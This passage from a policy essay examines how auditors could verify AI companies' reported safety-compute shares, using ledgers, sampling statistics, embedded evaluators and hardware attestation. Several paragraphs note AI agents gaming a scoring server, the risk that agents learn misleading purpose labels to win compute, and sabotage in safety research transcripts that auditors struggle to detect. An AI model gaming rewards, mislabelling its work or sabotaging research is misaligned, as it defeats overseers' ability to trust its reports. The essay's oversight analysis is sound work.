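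Someone can understand a job and still label it wrongly. The engineers behind the coding run that penalises cheating might pass a comprehension audit but disagree about whether the run was safety research. But the auditors would also ask why the team made its choices and check the answers against documents written at the time, which could reveal whether someone invented the safety purpose afterwards.

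IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) relies more on disclosure. It wants AI companies to publish how they divide their compute among tasks such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. It also wants to know how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems design, compared with those that people design. Safety is not among its example categories, so the coding run would appear under reinforcement learning. IFP does not recommend requiring this disclosure by law.

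IFP also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. To show that it had followed such a guideline, a company would need a rule for attributing resources to each category.

### Laws, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

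IFP finds that US federal and state laws impose only minimal requirements on companies to disclose how they automate AI research or divide their compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models used internally. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it might not protect an engineer who reports that a company's voluntary figure for safety compute includes too many product jobs.

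The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As IFP describes them, these duties do not include a breakdown of how companies use compute.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. The outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry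 Leaders*. None of the four commitments mentions compute, so an auditor could confirm that a company's monitors work without asking how many chips they use or whether the company counts the monitoring as safety work.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to agree on a way of counting safety compute.

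Embedded evaluators can check a company's count of its safety compute better than outsiders can, because they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company has started to give METR this kind of access. Anthropic cites compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators access instead.

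UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove certain information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal is justified.

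With that much access, METR could probably check a sample of safety labels, but someone would have to decide to do it. METR's assignment is to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. A separate review of Anthropic's research speed was going to cover how compute is split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part.

Who pays the evaluator matters too. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

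Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. Anthropic's safety compute may already cost around $350 million every six months, so it could reach the billion without any new spending if its ordinary safety research counts. An evaluator with other business at stake would be a poor choice to decide whether it does.

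In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face arise earlier in development. Auditors of safety compute have the same reason to want early access, since they can't tell from a finished model which of its training jobs the company counted as safety, or why.

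### A procedure assembled from these parts

None of these proposals includes a method for auditors to check a safety share. The procedure below combines parts of the proposals with lessons from the earlier cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The company keeps a ledger of every research job, including failed ones. Each entry gives the compute used, the program that ran and the person responsible, and the entries must add up to the total that the data centres recorded.
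2. Before a job starts, the person responsible writes down its purpose, its expected effect on capabilities, and whether the company would run it without a safety budget.
3. Auditors draw a sample of jobs and compare each label with the code, the results and earlier plans.
4. A year later, the auditors check whether a product team has adopted the result.
5. The company publishes a corrected safety share and says how much compute it moved into and out of the category.

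Suppose the lab records the coding run as safety research. The engineer in charge writes beforehand that it should reduce cheating from 20 to 5 percent of tasks and leave the share of problems solved honestly at about 60 percent. If cheating falls to 6 percent and honest solutions reach 61 percent, the label looks right. If cheating falls only to 17 percent while honest solutions rise to 75 percent, the auditors should look more closely at how the run rewarded the model and whether a product team had already planned it.

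A wrong prediction doesn't prove that a run was mislabeled, because experiments often surprise the people who run them. But chance surprises should sometimes favor safety and sometimes capability, so luck is a poor explanation when one team's safety runs repeatedly miss their safety targets and produce unexpected capability gains.

Using only the ledger of compute use, auditors could settle most disputes about whether a company delivered the safety compute it promised, but not disputes about whether it relabelled other work as safety research. A company that kept no plans from before it set its safety target would be hard to audit, because the auditors couldn't tell which jobs it had intended to run anyway.

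Adoption by a product team is no evidence that work was mislabelled as safety research. Learning from human feedback, for example, was safety research that product teams adopted. Adoption figures become useful when compared over several years. If the share of safety compute spent on work that product teams adopted rose from a fifth to three-fifths over a few years, the budget would probably have drifted towards commercial research, even if every label was correct.

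The adoption check could also discourage safety teams from sharing good methods with product teams, if they expect criticism whenever their work proves useful. The auditors should therefore report adoption separately and not deduct it from the safety share.

Bodkin and colleagues don't want companies to discipline employees who fail a comprehension audit. It would make sense to also protect engineers who mislabel a mixed job in good faith, because engineers who fear punishment will hide their doubts. Companies that withhold records should be treated more strictly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In an audit of safety compute, that could mean counting a job as misfiled if the company withheld its records.

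### Why the sample should follow the compute

Suppose the auditors pick 400 of a company's safety jobs at random and find that 48 do not belong in the category. The estimated error rate, p, is 48/400, or 12 percent. For a random sample of n jobs, the usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an observed rate of 12 percent in a sample of 400, the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8.8 and 15.2 percent.

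That is the share of jobs, however, and a few large runs may use most of the compute. Suppose the company ran 10,000 safety jobs that used 100,000 chip-hours in total.

| Type of job | Number of jobs | Chip-hours used | Expected in a sample of 400 jobs | Expected in a sample of 400 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs | 20 | 60,000 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Small jobs | 9,980 | 40,000 | 399.2 | 160 |

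If every job has the same chance of selection, the auditors have about a 44 percent chance of seeing no large runs. If the company misfiled half of the large runs and 12 percent of the small jobs, the auditors would typically report an error rate of about 12 percent, although roughly 35 percent of the safety compute was in the wrong category.

Auditors can estimate how much compute was misfiled as safety work by drawing 400 chip-hours at random from the ledger and examining the jobs that used them. A run that used 3,000 chip-hours is 3,000 times as likely to come up on any draw as a job that used one. If 48 of the 400 draws lead to misfiled jobs, the auditors can estimate that about 12 percent of the compute was misfiled, give or take 3.2 points.

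Each large run would come up about 12 times on average, but the auditors need to examine it only once, so they would review about 180 different jobs instead of 400. At half a working day per job, that would take one person 90 working days.

Auditors could reduce the margin of error further by examining all 20 large runs and sampling only the small jobs. If they made 160 draws from the small jobs and found 12 percent misfiled, the margin for those jobs would be about 5 percentage points. Small jobs use only 40 percent of the compute, so the margin for the whole budget would be about 2 points.

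Suppose the company reports that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, and auditors find that 12 percent of that was misclassified. Removing it leaves 5.3 percent. But the auditors should sample the other categories too, because the company may have filed some safety work under capabilities. If just 1 percent of the remaining research compute was really safety work, the corrected share would be about 6.2 percent, slightly more than the company reported. Auditors who checked only the safety category would wrongly conclude that the company had overstated its share.

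The margins of error also don't account for auditors' mistakes. If auditors wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct labels and caught every false one, an observed error rate of 12 percent would mean a true rate of about 7 percent. Two auditors should label each sampled job separately and publish how often they agreed. A strict written rule for mixed jobs would help them agree.

Auditors need a much smaller sample to detect a problem than to measure its size. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's research would fail a comprehension audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A regulator could start with a small random check of each company and order a full sample where the check finds misfiled work.

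### More complete logs and less reliable purposes

It is easier to keep records of how compute is used when AI agents do the research. A human researcher may change her mind and leave no record of why, but software can save every command an agent runs, every file it changes and every message it sends to other agents. An auditor could then see the failed attempts that used compute before a successful result.

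A company still has to decide to keep such records and let auditors read them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems described in public papers, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but they had released the step-by-step records or random seeds (numbers that make a program repeat the same random choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. These figures cover only public releases, and an AI company may well keep fuller records for itself.

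Agents also produce far more work for an auditor to read. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Sampling helps auditors deal with a large number of jobs, because a random sample of 400 chip-hours gives about the same precision whether the company ran 10,000 jobs or a million. Sampling doesn't help with jobs that have become harder to understand, or with results that nobody at the company has read closely.

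Purpose statements are harder to audit when agents write them. An agent assigned to a project called "reducing deception" will probably describe all of its jobs as ways to reduce deception, including those that mainly make the model better at programming. If safety jobs also get chips sooner, agents rewarded for completing experiments could learn which descriptions get them chips. They could learn this without being told to mislead anyone, just as Anthropic's agents gamed the scoring server in the April study without being told to. A statement written before the run would then be poor evidence of the run's purpose.

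One remedy is to have a person record the purpose of each batch of experiments and answer for it. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, including anything AI systems did. In an interview, an auditor could ask that person what the team would have done with a method that made the model more capable but no safer. Someone who had intended to pass it to the product team could still hide this, but would have to answer without an AI assistant's help.

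The company could also use a second AI model to check every label in the ledger, and the auditors could compare its results with their own on the jobs they had examined. This would be much cheaper than having people read everything. But a model similar to the one that wrote the purposes might fail to flag misleading ones, so the auditors should choose the model and keep its instructions secret from the research agents.

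Auditors may miss deliberate deception even when they have complete records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that auditors had great difficulty detecting sabotage in research transcripts.

### What hardware records can prove

Auditors might not have to trust the company for every figure in the ledger. IFP describes several technologies that could verify how a company uses its chips. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other limited signals, from which an auditor could infer what type of work was running. Automatic spot checks could rerun a small part of a job and compare the results. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to its agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these technologies is mature, and by some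 optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

Metering would help most with checking how much compute safety work received. Auditors could use the readings to show that a company had not delivered the compute it promised, without relying on its own logs of chip use, though they would still need the ledger to identify the safety jobs. Power use might distinguish training from serving customers, but a training run that reduces a model's cheating could have exactly the same power use as one that improves its programming.

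Attested computation can show which program ran. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor signs a statement that includes hashes, short digital fingerprints of the files involved. Changing a single character in a file changes its hash.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for safety benchmarks in *Attestable Audits*. The prototype produces a signed statement that links a score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test questions. Outsiders can then verify that a particular model earned the score on a particular test, without the company revealing its model or the auditor revealing the questions.

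The prototype is far from ready for a training ledger. It tested a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 prompts per benchmark and ran about 100 times more slowly than an ordinary GPU setup. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead considerably, but the technology they considered could not yet combine several GPUs, which large training runs require. Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the secure hardware.

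Even a perfect version could not establish a job's purpose. If the safety team and the product team each launched the coding run with the same program, data and starting model, the fingerprints would be identical. The signed records could prove that the run took place and, together with the meters, how much compute it used, but not whether the company would have run it without a safety budget.

Fingerprints could still make some false labels harder to sustain. If the company gave the auditors a fingerprint of each job's written purpose before the job began, they would notice if anyone rewrote the purpose later. The auditors could also check whether the code for any job in the safety ledger has the same fingerprint as the code for a job in an earlier product plan, which would suggest that the company had moved the work without changing it. Adding a blank line to the code would defeat that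 test, so for large runs the auditors would have to compare the programs directly.
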